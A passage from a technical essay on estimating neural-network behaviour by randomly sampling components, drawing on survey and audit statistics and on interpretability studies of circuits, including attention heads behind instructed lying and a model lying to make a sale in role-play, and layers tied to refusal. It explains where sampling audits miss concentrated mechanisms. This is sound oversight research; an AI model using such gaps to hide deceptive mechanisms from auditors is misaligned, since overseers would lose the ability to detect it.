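Oskin prefers the net total and argues that the opposing contributions are mostly housekeeping that keeps the residual stream organised. This may be the better way to explain a prediction, but estimating the net total from a random sample still requires including those contributions. If the net is 1, the negative contributions total about −20 and the positive ones about 21. Even if all the contributions were the same size, which is the best case for sampling, the error formula would require about 36,000 of the 46,080 components for a 10% error. Estimating the positive and negative totals separately doesn't help much, because independent 10% errors in each would give their difference a typical error of nearly three times the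 net.

Oskin could calculate every direct contribution from the model's weights and activity, so there was no need to sample. Measuring effects by ablating each component separately takes more computation. A sample of these effects can be used to estimate their sum, but that sum may differ from the components' combined effect. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors, the token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components responded to the change.

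### Sampling the large components more often

Survey statisticians reduce the error by using whatever they know about the population before they draw. In stratified sampling they divide the frame into groups, called strata, sample each one separately and add up the estimates:

estimated total = Σ (size of stratum × average effect in its sample)

In stratified sampling, only variation within strata contributes to the error. The Survey Statistician (2023) traces modern sampling theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman that showed the benefits of this design. Layers are convenient strata, but they reduce the error only if average effects differ between layers. Grouping components by their likely importance usually helps more. If a score that takes little compute places all five large components of the concentrated model among its top 25, an auditor who studies all 25 and draws another 25 from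 the remaining 975 estimates the total as exactly 100 every time.

Financial auditors take this further with monetary-unit sampling, which samples individual recorded dollars. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review by a US National Research Council panel, describes the procedure. The auditor keeps a running total of the recorded amounts, selects a dollar at fixed intervals, and checks the item containing each selected dollar. With $1 million on the books and a sample of 50, the interval is $20,000. A $2,000 item then has a 10% chance of selection, and any item of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

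In general, each item has a size measure z that is known in advance. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, give the probability that item i enters the sample as

πᵢ = n × zᵢ / Z

where Z is the sum of all the size measures. If the result is above 1, the item is certain to be in the sample, and the auditor recalculates the probabilities of the others for the places that remain.

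The large items are now over-represented, so multiplying the sample's sum by N/n would give far too high a total. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, provided the standard correction, which is to divide each measured effect by its probability of selection:

estimated total = Σ xᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sample

If a component has a 10% chance of selection, its effect is multiplied by ten when it is selected, so on average it contributes exactly its own effect. The estimate is unbiased as long as every component with an effect has some chance of selection. In a simple random sample, every selection probability πᵢ is n/N and the formula reduces to the usual one.

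If πᵢ were exactly proportional to xᵢ, every term in the sum would be the same and the estimate would always equal T. Setting πᵢ this way would require already knowing the effects, but *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) points out that an easily computed measure correlated with them is enough in practice. For neural networks, an obvious candidate is a gradient-based estimate of each component's effect.

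### A good size measure and one with a gap

Suppose a score that takes little compute gives 10 to each of the five large components in the concentrated model and 0.1 to each of the other 995. If 50 components are sampled with probability proportional to score, the formula gives each large component a value of 50 × 10/149.5, or about 3.3. This is above 1, so all five are certain to be in the sample, and the other 45 sampled components have no effect. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is therefore exactly 100, even though the score is wrong for every component. Simple random sampling needs 952 components for a 10% error.

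Now suppose the score misses one of the five and gives it 0.1 as well. The other four are still certain to be in the sample, and the remaining 46 places go to 996 components that look alike. The missed component has a 4.6% chance of selection, which leaves two possible results:

- In 95.4% of samples it is absent, and the estimate is 80.
- In 4.6% of samples it is present. Its effect of 20 then counts as 433, and the estimate is 513.

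The average estimate is still 100, and the typical error of 91% is less than half that of simple random sampling. The usual estimate is 80 instead of 0, which is much closer to the truth. But nearly every auditor using this score would report 80 and have no sign that anything was missing. If the score were zero, the component could never enter the sample and the estimate would be 80 every time. For this reason, the National Research Council panel recommends separately checking items recorded as zero. A component auditor can give every component a minimum chance of selection, which removes the bias but not the rare, very high estimates.

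The difference estimator, which *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) discusses alongside Horvitz-Thompson, uses the score differently but has the same problem. It starts from a predicted effect for every component and uses the sample to correct the predicted total. If the prediction is right for 999 components but is zero for the fifth large one, the predicted total is 80. A simple random sample of 50 misses that component 95% of the time, and the estimate then stays at 80.

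### Why the standard error gives false assurance

In practice an auditor doesn't know k and has to estimate the error from the sample itself. The usual standard error is

N × √(1/n − 1/N) × s

where s is the standard deviation of the sampled effects. If the sample contains no large effects, s is small, and the formula gives a small error however large the missing effects are.

In the concentrated model, 77% of samples contain only zeros. The estimate is then 0 with a standard error of 0, which looks like perfect precision even though the sample missed every nonzero component. A sample with one large component gives an estimate of 400 with a standard error of 390, so its 95% interval is very wide but contains the true total. Over all samples, the nominal 95% interval contains the true total only 23% of the time.

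An auditor might be suspicious of a sample of only zeros, but would have less reason to suspect a typical sample from the lopsided model. In 95% of samples, the dominant component is absent and all 50 effects are about 0.05. The estimate is then 50, half the true total, with a standard error of zero, and the sample looks just like one from a diffuse model.

Accountants have known about this problem for decades, because most items in a set of accounts are correct and a few may be badly wrong. The National Research Council panel reports simulations in which 1% of items were overstated. With samples of 50, the true total error was above the upper limit of the 95% interval 65% of the time, rather than the expected 2.5%. With samples of 800, this still happened 14% of the time.

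Sampling in proportion to size doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The panel also summarises tests on populations built from real audit data, using samples of 100. In one population where 0.5% of items had errors, intervals with nominal confidence of about 95% from size-proportional sampling contained the true value less than 18% of the time. When 30% of items had errors, the intervals contained it 92% of the time.

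*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a classifier's scores to choose online content for review. It reports the more optimistic result that, in practice, less accurate scores can widen intervals instead of causing bias. This is reasonable when a sample contains many items that the classifier got wrong. But when the score misses a single large component, the interval widens only in the few samples that include it.

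Auditors can avoid the false precision if they know the largest error that any item could have. Kenneth Stringer, an accountant at Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, developed a bound in the early 1960s that assumes no item is overstated by more than its recorded amount. When a monetary-unit sample of n contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the total error is

Z × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

where Z is the total recorded amount. For a sample of 50 that is 5.8% of the books. Berger and colleagues note that the Stringer bound is usually much higher than the true error, which can lead auditors to reject acceptable accounts.

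No recorded amount limits a component's effect. Suppose an auditor somehow knew that no effect in the concentrated model was above 20. If a simple random sample of 50 components all had zero effect, the auditor could conclude that at most about 5.8% of the 1,000 components, or 58, have any effect. The bound on the total would then be 58 × 20, or about 1,160, which is valid but more than eleven times the true total.

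Unlike an accountant, a component auditor can check the estimated total by ablating every component in the frame at once and comparing the change with the estimate. If the joint effect is 100 and the estimate is 0, the sample has clearly missed something. An estimate of 50 is harder to interpret. The sample may have missed a large component, or the single effects may be too small because other components compensate when only one is ablated.

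## Evidence that behaviours depend on few components

The random sample size an auditor needs depends on how concentrated the behaviour is, which only experiments on real networks can show. Most published experiments find that a small set of components accounts for most of a behaviour. As a control, the more careful experiments also alter random sets of the same size. These controls are useful to an auditor, who would also draw components at random.

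Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small is an early and much-studied case. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Their explanation was one of the first nearly complete accounts of a language model's behaviour. Newer studies look at larger models and often at single neurons, which are far more numerous than attention heads.

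### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues found their circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement using sentences from four templates. One is "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". For each template, they scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair with one singular and one plural subject. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and tested them on 40 other pairs to guard against neurons that had scored well by luck.

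To calculate the prevalence of the 200-neuron circuit, an auditor has to count the circuit and the population in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each position in the text, and "The secretaries near the cars" has five positions, so the population is about 2.3 million neuron-position pairs. The circuit is about one in 11,500 of them. Dividing 200 by the number of neurons would overstate the share fivefold.

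An auditor who samples neurons and studies each one at every position can use the 458,752 neurons as the sampling frame, but must then count each relevant neuron only once. One neuron for this template matters at the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so there are probably fewer than 200 distinct relevant neurons.

The size of the circuit also depends on how researchers score the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, a common method that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The difference disappeared when they switched to relevance patching, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass.

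They compare random circuits with circuits found by relevance patching on five other tasks, using larger parts (whole heads and MLPs). Averaged over circuits of every size, from empty to the whole model, faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.74 for random circuits and by 0.08 for relevance-patching circuits.

The choice of component affects circuit size much more than the scoring method does. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, to produce the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that circuits are about 100 times smaller when the components are the activations before this projection than when they are the numbers after it. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear step to each activation separately, which gives single neurons a special status that the output numbers lack.

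An auditor could misread the higher prevalence of relevant units after the projection. If the circuit there has 20,000 units instead of 200, and each layer has 4,096 output numbers instead of 14,336 neurons, prevalence rises from 0.009% to about 3%. A random sample would then need about 100 units, instead of about 34,000, to have a 95% chance of including a relevant one. But the model is the same, and each relevant unit now carries a much smaller piece of the behaviour, so finding one tells the auditor much less.

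### Six neurons for "an"

Researchers picked verb agreement as a behaviour to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron influenced the next token and kept the five most influential in each layer. They linked neurons that were kept together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to split the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities. They tested the communities on about ten million new prompts.

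One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Six of its neurons are in six different layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues tested these six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and grows as the probabilities move apart. They count the prediction as preserved when the divergence is at most 0.2 and as disrupted when it is at least 0.7.

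| Neurons ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| Six random neurons | near 0 |
| All except four that are active on most kinds of text | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six community neurons | 0.05 |

The six neurons are therefore enough to preserve the prediction on most of these prompts, and removing them disrupts it more than removing almost everything in the six layers does. Because an ablation effect can exceed the supposed total, it isn't a reliable measure of a component's share of the behaviour.

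Testing this community's neurons one at a time would mislead an auditor. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues kept each possible subset of the six neurons in turn and ablated the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers, except the four active ones. With all six in place, the KL divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though one neuron can produce most of the effect when it is the only one left. They call this redundant voting. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

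The method found thousands of communities, but they cover only part of what the model does. With communities of at most 128 neurons, a community could explain at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of the new prompts. In a smaller run, the figure was 9.9% for real communities and 2.9% after Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The share of prompts falls to 3.3% if one community has to explain at least 12 layers. These explanations account for only part of a prediction.

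### Top-ranked heads and random heads

The clearest comparison with random components concerns lying. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an instruction to lie. In a run where the model was answering honestly, they replaced one attention head's output with that head's average output under the lying instruction, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference from the correct answer towards the wrong one.

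Most of the model's 1,024 heads had little or no effect, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Yang and colleagues then ranked the heads by effect and patched the top one, then the top two together, and so on up to the top 30. Patching the first few recovered most of the instruction's effect, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads recovered almost none of it.

The sampling formulas predict that if five heads matter, a random set of 30 has only about a 14% chance of including any of them. An auditor who patched such a set would usually conclude that heads play no part in the lie.

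Ranking heads and testing them on the same examples can make the top heads look better than they are. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how models retrieve information from earlier in the text, avoids this by choosing eight heads in one layer on separate examples and keeping that choice for the main experiments. Transplanting only those heads' outputs from another run made the model give the predicted answer 40% of the time, up from 4%. When the model's whole state at that point was transplanted but the eight heads were held fixed, the model gave the predicted answer 3% of the time.

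Concentration also varies between models. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on contradictory biographies of fictional people and intervened on the heads that favoured one version. The effect levelled off after the top 2% of heads in Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B, but was spread over many more in GPT2-XL. The prevalence measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the prevalence in another, even for the same task.

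### The sample an auditor would need

Suppose an auditor wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six "an" neurons and knows which six layers to sample. The sample misses all six with a probability of about (1 − n/86,016)^6. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n ≈ 86,016 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 33,800

The auditor has to study 39% of the neurons in those layers. A sample of 1,000 would have a 7% chance of including one of the six.

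The same calculation gives very different answers for other sets. The table includes a set of heads from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). These heads control whether a model reports the position of a change that researchers injected into its activity.

| Behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B | Sampling frame | Relevant components | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
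| Reporting an injected change | 1,024 heads | 32 | about 90 |
| Verb agreement | 458,752 neurons | up to 200 | about 6,800 |
| Vowel after "an", layers known | 86,016 neurons | 6 | about 33,800 |
| Vowel after "an", layers unknown | 458,752 neurons | 6 | about 180,000 |

The 32 heads are 3.1% of the total. The study also reports shares of 2.8% for Qwen3-4B and 4.2% for Gemma-3-12B, which come to 32 heads in each model. The identical counts suggest that the researchers set the group size themselves. If so, the 3.1% figure is weak evidence of how many heads matter.

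These sample sizes all assume perfect sensitivity. An auditor who ablated neurons one at a time could miss the "an" mechanism even after testing all 86,016.

### Testing published circuits against random ones

A small circuit can look impressive when nobody has checked how well an arbitrary one would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compares six circuits with arbitrary ones. Two are synthetic circuits that a program built into a network, so the correct circuit was known. The other four come from trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small, one for indirect-object identification and one for comparing years ("greater-than"). The other two are in much smaller transformers, one for repeating earlier text (induction) and one for filling in variable names in documentation (docstring). Each circuit is a set of connections between heads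 and MLPs, so the population here is connections.

The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it has a chosen number of connections. They draw 100 of these and count how many are less faithful than the published circuit. The published circuit passes if it beats at least 96, the number needed to conclude with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits built this way.

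The circuits from GPT-2 small did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random ones containing 30%. This is strong evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary, but it is less surprising than it sounds because a random circuit can be nearly as large as the model and still fail. If a behaviour needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit leaves out each with a probability of 10%, it keeps all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Passing the test shows that some of a circuit's connections are hard to replace, but the circuit may also include many that do nothing.

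The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections, and the circuit fails if it has even one. The test removes one connection at a time and measures how much the output changes. Removing even an irrelevant connection is likely to change the output somewhat, so the test needs a baseline. For this, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, which they assumed was useless, and then removed one of the new connections. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the GPT-2 small circuits. A connection in the published circuit counts as unnecessary if the evidence shows that removing it doesn't typically change the output more than removing one of these added connections. The threshold is again 90%, with a correction for testing many connections.

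Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed. The greater-than circuit could lose about half of its connections, and the indirect-object circuit about a fifth, with little effect on faithfulness. The induction circuit passed. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. Its main results list a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections differed clearly from the baseline.

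Two further tests check more strictly whether the circuit leaves anything out. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the others did so on 3% to 10%. In the independence test, removing the circuit should leave a network whose performance is unrelated to the original model's. Only the induction circuit and the synthetic circuits passed.

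A circuit that fails minimality contains unnecessary components, so the behaviour is more concentrated than the published size suggests. If a circuit fails equivalence or independence, it probably omits relevant components, and the behaviour is less concentrated than the size suggests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed in both ways, so an auditor can't treat a published circuit's size as an upper or a lower bound on the number of relevant components. Establishing the true minimum takes much more computation.

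### Circuits that change between examples

A prevalence figure also assumes that the same components are relevant each time the behaviour occurs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

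They did this once for whole heads and MLPs (234 to 1,188 per model) and once for neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). The figures below are for two automated scoring methods, integrated gradients first and relevance patching second.

| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29 and 27 points |

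The same heads and MLPs recur across examples, but mostly because the model needs them for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them entire MLPs. An auditor who samples and ablates one of these and sees addition fail has found a component that addition depends on, but not one specific to addition. Testing the same ablation on an unrelated task would show this.

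The neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. Ablating the recurring neurons still usually reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of random neurons from outside the circuit, although indirect-object identification was an exception.

In a model with 300,000 neurons, each example's circuit has 30,000 by construction. If 4% of those belong to the task's circuit, each example's circuit contains about 1,200 of the task's neurons. Every neuron in the task's circuit appears in at least half of the examples' circuits, so the task's circuit has roughly 1,200 to 2,400 neurons, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the model. A random sample of about 370 to 750 neurons would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This is far more practical than the sample needed for the "an" neurons, but a relevant neuron might play no part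 in up to half of the examples, so the auditor would have to test each neuron on many prompts.

The scoring method is another source of doubt, because different methods would give an auditor different lists of relevant components. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs, and 16% of their combined neurons. By comparison, the head-and-MLP circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Both methods do support the broad contrast between large and small components.

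### Where refusal is located

Refusing harmful requests is closer to what a safety auditor cares about. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared safety-trained models with matching models that lacked this training. In both pairs, refusal depended more on the MLPs than on attention and was concentrated in the middle of the network. The main tests each used at most 30 harmful prompts, chosen because the two models responded to them differently.

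Uneven placement across layers is weaker evidence than a small circuit, since a few layers still contain tens of thousands of neurons. It still gives an auditor a reason to treat layers as strata and sample some more heavily than others. But Zong and colleagues also found that the contributions of different groups of layers aren't additive, so an auditor can't estimate the total by measuring each group separately.

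### Which behaviours researchers study

Researchers tend to study behaviours that they expect to have small circuits. Verb agreement, copying and indirect object identification each have one right answer, which the model gives in a single token, and it is easy to write matched sentences that differ only in the relevant word. These properties make a circuit easier to find and may also make a small circuit more likely. A study that finds no small circuit is less likely to become a well-known example.

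Artificial data can add to the bias. Pham and colleagues found that heads specialising in one of two conflicting facts were far more common for fictional people than for real-world subjects, and that their interventions worked much less well on the real-world subjects.

The search by Shilov and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it started from a broad collection of text. Its figure of 10.3% is a better indication of how often small groups of neurons explain part of a prediction than hand-picked circuits are. The true figure could be higher, because the method covers only the last position in the prompt and can miss a group that rarely appears in the text or whose neurons the clustering algorithm separates. Shilov and colleagues also acknowledge that the method finds frequent behaviours more easily. They suggest, but haven't tested, that training may concentrate computations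 that the model uses often and that need precise answers, such as closing a bracket, because a dedicated group of neurons reduces interference from other tasks. If they are right, rare behaviours and those without a precise answer would be less concentrated.

Deception may depend on few components in some cases and many in others. The handful of heads that Yang and colleagues found would be hard to catch by random sampling, but easier for an auditor who can rank heads. However, their patching experiments covered only lies that the prompt had ordered, about statements that were plainly true or false. They also studied role-play in which a model lied to make a sale without being told to, and found similar patterns in its overall activity, but they didn't test whether the same heads were responsible.

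## Evidence that a random subset can represent a whole layer

In the circuit experiments, which measured which components a model uses, random sets of heads or neurons did almost nothing. But in experiments that measure what information a layer contains, a large enough random subset of neurons often contains almost all of it. An auditor who wants to show that information can be read from a layer may therefore need only a modest random sample.

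### A random fifth of an image classifier's last layer

The first systematic evidence came from image classifiers. Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 30 networks in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, including ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. ResNet50's penultimate layer, the last one before the output, has 2,048 neurons. They ran the network on CIFAR10, a different set of images with ten classes, and trained linear probes to predict the class from the layer's activity. A probe trained on a random 20% of the neurons (about 410) came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them.

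It hardly mattered which neurons were in the subset, since accuracy varied little between five random picks. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. The layer is redundant because part of it can do the work of the whole, and the redundancy is diffused because almost any large enough part will do. They measure it as

DR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of random neurons whose probes reach, on average, a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. With δ = 0.9, the results for ResNet50 were:

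| Image set | Classes | DR | Random neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.90 | about 205 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 0.90 | about 205 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 0.50 | about 1,024 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.20 | about 1,638 |

These values are rough because Nanda and colleagues tried only some subset sizes. Tasks with more classes seem to need more neurons, but the network matters too. VGG16, an older classifier with 4,096 neurons in the same position, had a DR of 0.80 on Flowers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a sample size that worked for one question or model will work for another.

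Redundancy also requires a wide layer. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight penultimate neurons, probes needed more than 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy. Dropout made almost no difference, even though it silences random neurons during training and so might spread information out.

### Comparing a subset with the layer directly

Nanda and colleagues also compared subsets with the full layer without using any task. Their similarity score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is based on which images produce similar activity. For each pair of images, the researcher multiplies the two activity patterns neuron by neuron and adds up the products. This gives a table K for the subset and a table L for the whole layer. After shifting both so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

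CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional, so the same images are alike in the subset and in the layer. In a ResNet50 trained to resist images altered to mislead it, a random subset of 10% of the neurons scored above 0.9 against the full layer. Two random subsets of that size scored about 0.8 against each other.

CKA hardly changed between image sets, even though probe accuracy changed a lot. CKA gives most weight to the patterns that vary most, so a subset can score highly and still lose the small difference between two kinds of flower. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that a subset contains any particular piece of information.

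To explain why random subsets do so well, Nanda and colleagues compared them with principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. The top k components capture as much of the variation as any k directions can. Probes on k random neurons did about as well as probes on the top k components once k reached about 20% of the layer, but worse for smaller k.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that a large random subset captures roughly as much variation as any set of k dimensions could. The probes' matching accuracies are consistent with this but don't establish it, because two probes will also match in accuracy if each receives all the information the task requires.

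### Tests in language models

The closest tests in language models use text encoders, which turn a passage into one list of numbers called an embedding. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) deleted a random half of the numbers in each embedding from six encoders, repeating the test ten times per encoder. On 12 classification tasks, every encoder kept at least 95% of its original performance on average. On 14 retrieval tasks, which require finding the right document in a collection, five encoders kept at least 94% and the sixth kept 87%.

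They then removed one dimension at a time and found that performance often rose. In the encoder E5-large, this happened for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks. They propose that random deletion lowers performance only slightly because it removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. However, each removal changed E5-large's score of about 0.714 by less than 0.001, so many of these dimensions may make no real difference.

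Harder tasks need more dimensions here too. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that classification held up best as dimensions were removed, while retrieval declined steadily. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a study of compressed embeddings, found that one encoder's classification performance stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, while retrieval was already worse at 1,024. Retrieval depends on finer detail because it has to distinguish one document from many similar ones.

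Some developers train encoders so that the first few dimensions work well alone. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, tested eight existing encoders and ten new ones, and found that this training gave a clear advantage only after they removed about 80% of the dimensions. They always removed the last dimensions rather than a random selection.

The results are much less encouraging when a model has to write text. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) also removed the first or last half of the final hidden state in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's score fell from 68% to 58% or 59% and Qwen's from 72% to 71%. But on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, both models' scores fell from about 76% to below 5%.

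On SQuAD v2, a reading test, every halved model scored exactly 50.07%, the score a model would get by calling every question unanswerable. The paper still counts SQuAD v2 as another task on which models maintain their performance after being halved.

The collapse in mathematics probably comes from errors that build up over a long answer. If a model picks an acceptable token 99% of the time, it gets through 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. The models also had to use the remaining half of the neurons with their original output weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset. A new probe can learn to rely on whichever neurons are left, but the model can't, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model would still work with only those neurons.

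### Averages hide rare failures

Dropping neurons may reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others, even when average accuracy holds up. Nanda and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient of accuracy across classes rose as they dropped neurons. Accuracy was almost uniform across classes with the full layer, but with fewer neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the loss. The probes' predictions also became more uniform. They warn that using fewer neurons for efficiency could therefore be unfair to some classes.

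Average properties survive subsampling better than rare ones. Suppose a probe is 90% accurate on each of 100 equally common classes. If a random subset loses all information about ten classes and keeps the other 90 intact, average accuracy falls to 81%. That is 90% of the original accuracy, so the subset still passes at δ = 0.9. Information that matters on one prompt in 10,000 could disappear without visibly changing the average, so an auditor interested in a rare behaviour has to measure accuracy on examples of that behaviour.

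### Task complexity and random projections

Neuroscientists have faced a more extreme version of this problem for decades, because they typically record hundreds of neurons from circuits that contain millions or billions. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 20 experiments and found that a few dimensions usually captured most of the variation in the recordings. In one case, 12 dimensions did so for 993 neurons.

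Their explanation is that the tasks were simple. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target in time T, and the pattern of activity across its neurons takes a time τ to change appreciably. Activity can then turn in only a limited number of new directions during the reach. Gao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of dimensions, which they call the neural task complexity (NTC):

NTC = √(2/π) × T/τ

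A reach of 600 milliseconds with τ = 100 milliseconds gives an NTC of 0.80 × 6, or about 4.8, so the activity can fill at most about five dimensions, however many neurons the experimenter records. If the task also varies in another way, such as the direction of the reach, the NTC grows by a factor of roughly the range of directions divided by the change in direction that noticeably alters the activity.

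The NTC also determines how many neurons the experimenter needs. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, give the formula

M ≥ (1/ε) × K × log(NTC)

where M is the number of recorded neurons, K is the number of ways in which the task varies, and ε is the tolerated relative error in the distances between activity patterns. For the simple reach, K is 1. With ε = 0.2 and natural logarithms, the formula gives 8 neurons. A task ten times as complex needs 19, and one a hundred times as complex needs 31. These numbers are better as a guide to how the requirement grows than as exact sample sizes, since the theory establishes only proportionality.

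The formula comes from the theory of random projections. A random projection replaces a long list of numbers with a few random mixtures of all of them, and it preserves the distances between such lists well. Recording a random subset of neurons has a similar effect if activity isn't aligned with single neurons.

The reason follows from the error formula for totals. The squared distance between two activity patterns is a sum over neurons of squared differences, so a random sample of n neurons can estimate it like any other total. If the difference between the patterns points in a random direction, many neurons contribute to it. The effective number of components, k, is then about N/3, and for small samples the formula gives

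squared relative error ≈ 2/n

A sample of 200 neurons estimates the squared distance with a typical error of 10%, whether the layer has 10,000 neurons or 10 million. But if the two patterns differ in only one neuron (k = 1), the typical error for a sample of 200 neurons out of 10,000 is 700%.

To preserve the whole geometry, a sample must preserve many distances at once. The chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially as the sample grows, so covering ten times as many distances takes only a fixed number of extra neurons. This is why the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the complexity. By the 2/n approximation, however, halving the error takes four times as many neurons, so the 1/ε in Gao and Ganguli's formula seems to underestimate the number needed when the error is small.

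*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* calls the assumption of random directions crucial, because it means that every neuron carries some information about the collective activity. The assumption is doubtful for artificial networks. Nanda and colleagues found that probes on random neurons did much better than probes on random projections of the same size, so the neurons in their networks aren't interchangeable with arbitrary directions. This difference helped random sampling on their tasks, but a random sample could easily miss rare information that sits in one neuron.

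Low dimensionality can also be a product of the experiment. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) shows that networks with random connections reproduce the dimensionality of recordings from monkey motor cortex once the analysis accounts for the short recording time. Dimensionality alone is therefore not enough to infer how a network is wired. Similarly, a layer may look low-dimensional in an audit only because the auditor used a narrow set of prompts.

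### Properties that a random subset distorts

A subsample can preserve distances between activity patterns, but it loses many properties of the network as a whole. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg, 2022) reviews cases in which even a representative sample gives a biased estimate.

If a researcher samples 10% of the units in a network, a sampled unit with 100 connections will appear to have about ten, because the rest lead to units outside the sample. The sample contains both ends of only about 1% of all connections. Multiplying the observed counts by ten can correct the average, but the distribution of connections across units may still have the wrong shape. An unsampled unit that drives two sampled ones can also make them appear connected even if they are not, because their activity rises and falls together.

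A small random sample can also be enough to estimate the branching parameter m, the average number of units that each active unit activates at the next step. The usual method estimates m from how well total activity at one step predicts activity at the next. In a small sample, much of the variation is noise from which units happen to be observed, so the prediction is poor and the estimate is too low. Levina and colleagues describe a method that correlates activity over many delays. Random sampling weakens all of these correlations by the same factor but doesn't change how quickly they fade as the delay grows, so m can be calculated from the rate of fading. In many recurrent networks, this works even with a single observed unit.

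The sampling method also matters. In a model of spreading activity, random sampling roughly preserved the distribution of burst sizes, while observing one compact patch produced peaks that the full system's distribution didn't have. This may be another reason not to sample a few complete layers of a neural network.

An auditor can correct a bias like the one in m only by knowing how sampling affects that particular quantity.

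### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

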